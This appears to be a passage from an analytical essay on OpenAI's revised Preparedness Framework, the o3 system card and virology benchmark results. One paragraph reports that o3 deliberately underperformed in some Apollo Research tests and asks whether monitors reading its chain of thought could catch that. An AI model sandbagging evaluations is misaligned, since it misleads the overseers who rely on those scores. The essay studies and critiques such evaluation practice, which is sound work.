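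Adler was right about the text, but the change probably had little effect on this comparison. The pre-mitigation version of Deep Research lacked the added safety training, but OpenAI did not say it had been trained to make weapons. In the o1 card, OpenAI included a fine-tuned GPT-4o in a test of laboratory software, but not a fine-tuned o1. OpenAI therefore seems to have dropped a promise it had kept only in part, and the helpful-only o3 served much the same purpose as these earlier research versions.

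The missing test would matter most if somebody stole o3, because a thief could fine-tune it. OpenAI did run such a test when it prepared to release the weights of a later model, gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuning the model for misuse to see whether it could reach High. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, though OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days.

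OpenAI also dropped the 2023 rule that required new tests each time a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must test before a covered release, and it selects a version to test during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

OpenAI made a decent argument for the change, which is that reasoning models can gain new abilities with less additional training than earlier models needed, so a rule based on compute could miss those abilities. But the old rule also required tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough", which would have covered at least some of these cases. In practice, OpenAI tested o3 throughout training and again just before release, as it had with o1 and Deep Research.

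The biggest practical difference was the kind of evidence used. The new framework separates "scalable evaluations", automated tests with indicator thresholds, from "deep dives", which can include expert testing or laboratory studies. If a model stays below the thresholds, the SAG does not need to go on to deep dives. OpenAI said in its announcement of the new version, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that it would continue the deep dives to check that the automated tests were "measuring the right things". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman described the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

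OpenAI published less evidence about biological risk as its models came closer to High. It listed ten kinds of biological and chemical test for o1, including exercises with dozens of experts. It listed six for Deep Research, along with the specialists' attempts to design novel weapons. It listed four for o3, all of them sets of questions. US and UK government institutes also had early access to test o3's biological abilities, but the card does not include their results.

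Some smaller differences affect the scores themselves:

- OpenAI repaired a few CTF challenges after testing o1, and it fixed the grading of some internal coding tasks, which it thought might have added one to five points to earlier models' scores.
- It gave the experts' consensus score on faulty protocols as 57% in the o1 card and 54% in the later ones.
- o1's score on SWE-bench Verified came from a weaker scaffold than the other two, so the table exaggerates its distance from them.
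- The hacking and PaperBench scores without browsing avoid contamination, but they also leave out some real help that a user with a web connection would get.

Low scores are also less reassuring because o3 had deliberately underperformed in some of Apollo Research's tests. Measurements that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026 showed that when o3 reasoned at length, it followed instructions about what to write in its chain of thought only about 1% of the time. Such poor control makes it less likely that o3 could have hidden deliberate underperformance from someone reading its reasoning. But OpenAI did not report whether anyone had checked o3's reasoning in the Preparedness tests for signs of deliberate underperformance.

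### The Virology Capabilities Test

Some outside evidence about o3 came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. It measures whether a model can troubleshoot complicated virology experiments. The post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions.

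This gives a very different impression from OpenAI's own virology test, which also came from SecureBio. OpenAI reported only that all its models scored above the human average on that test. The scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer and the average person scored 40%. But the system card gave readers no way to tell that o3 was about twice as good as a specialist at this kind of problem.

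*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found a similar gap. Justen tested 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight sets of biology questions. On the VCT questions that need no images, o3 again did twice as well as expert virologists. The best score on those questions rose more than fourfold over the period.

Whether this should have put o3 at High depends on how much expert advice helps a novice. With o1, OpenAI had stressed the hands-on skills that novices lack. The VCT tests whether a model can tell why an experiment failed and what to try next, which is part of what an experienced colleague provides. For a novice, having that advice at any hour removes one of the main obstacles, or at least a large part of it.

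But someone who understands the experiment wrote each VCT question and included the relevant details. A novice might not notice the problem, or might describe it too badly for o3 to help. Good advice also doesn't provide manual skill or a sterile workspace. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains, so its results are only a proxy for knowledge about the most dangerous pathogens.

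In *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, the Center for AI Safety concluded that AI seemed to have surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge, and warned that bad actors could misuse it. The Center helped create the benchmark, so its opinion is not independent. Its conclusion is also about knowledge, whereas the High threshold is about whether a novice could create a threat.

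The VCT therefore strongly supports a rating of at least Medium under the old rules, since a tool that outperforms most virologists in their own specialties can presumably help them. It also makes the "below High" rating look less clear-cut than OpenAI's short summary suggests. The SAG could reasonably find that nobody had shown o3 would enable a novice, but it would have been much harder to rule that out. Three months later, OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent by whether it could rule this out, and treated that model as High.

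Later results suggest that a high VCT score alone cannot establish how dangerous a model is. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model built for programming scored about as well as human experts on the questions without images, and no better than other open-source models, so matching a virologist on this test was no longer unusual by 2026. Developers now also use a companion test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about the pathogens that biosecurity experts consider most likely to serve as weapons. It comes closer to the danger OpenAI is trying to measure, but like the VCT, it tests what a model knows and doesn't measure how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory.
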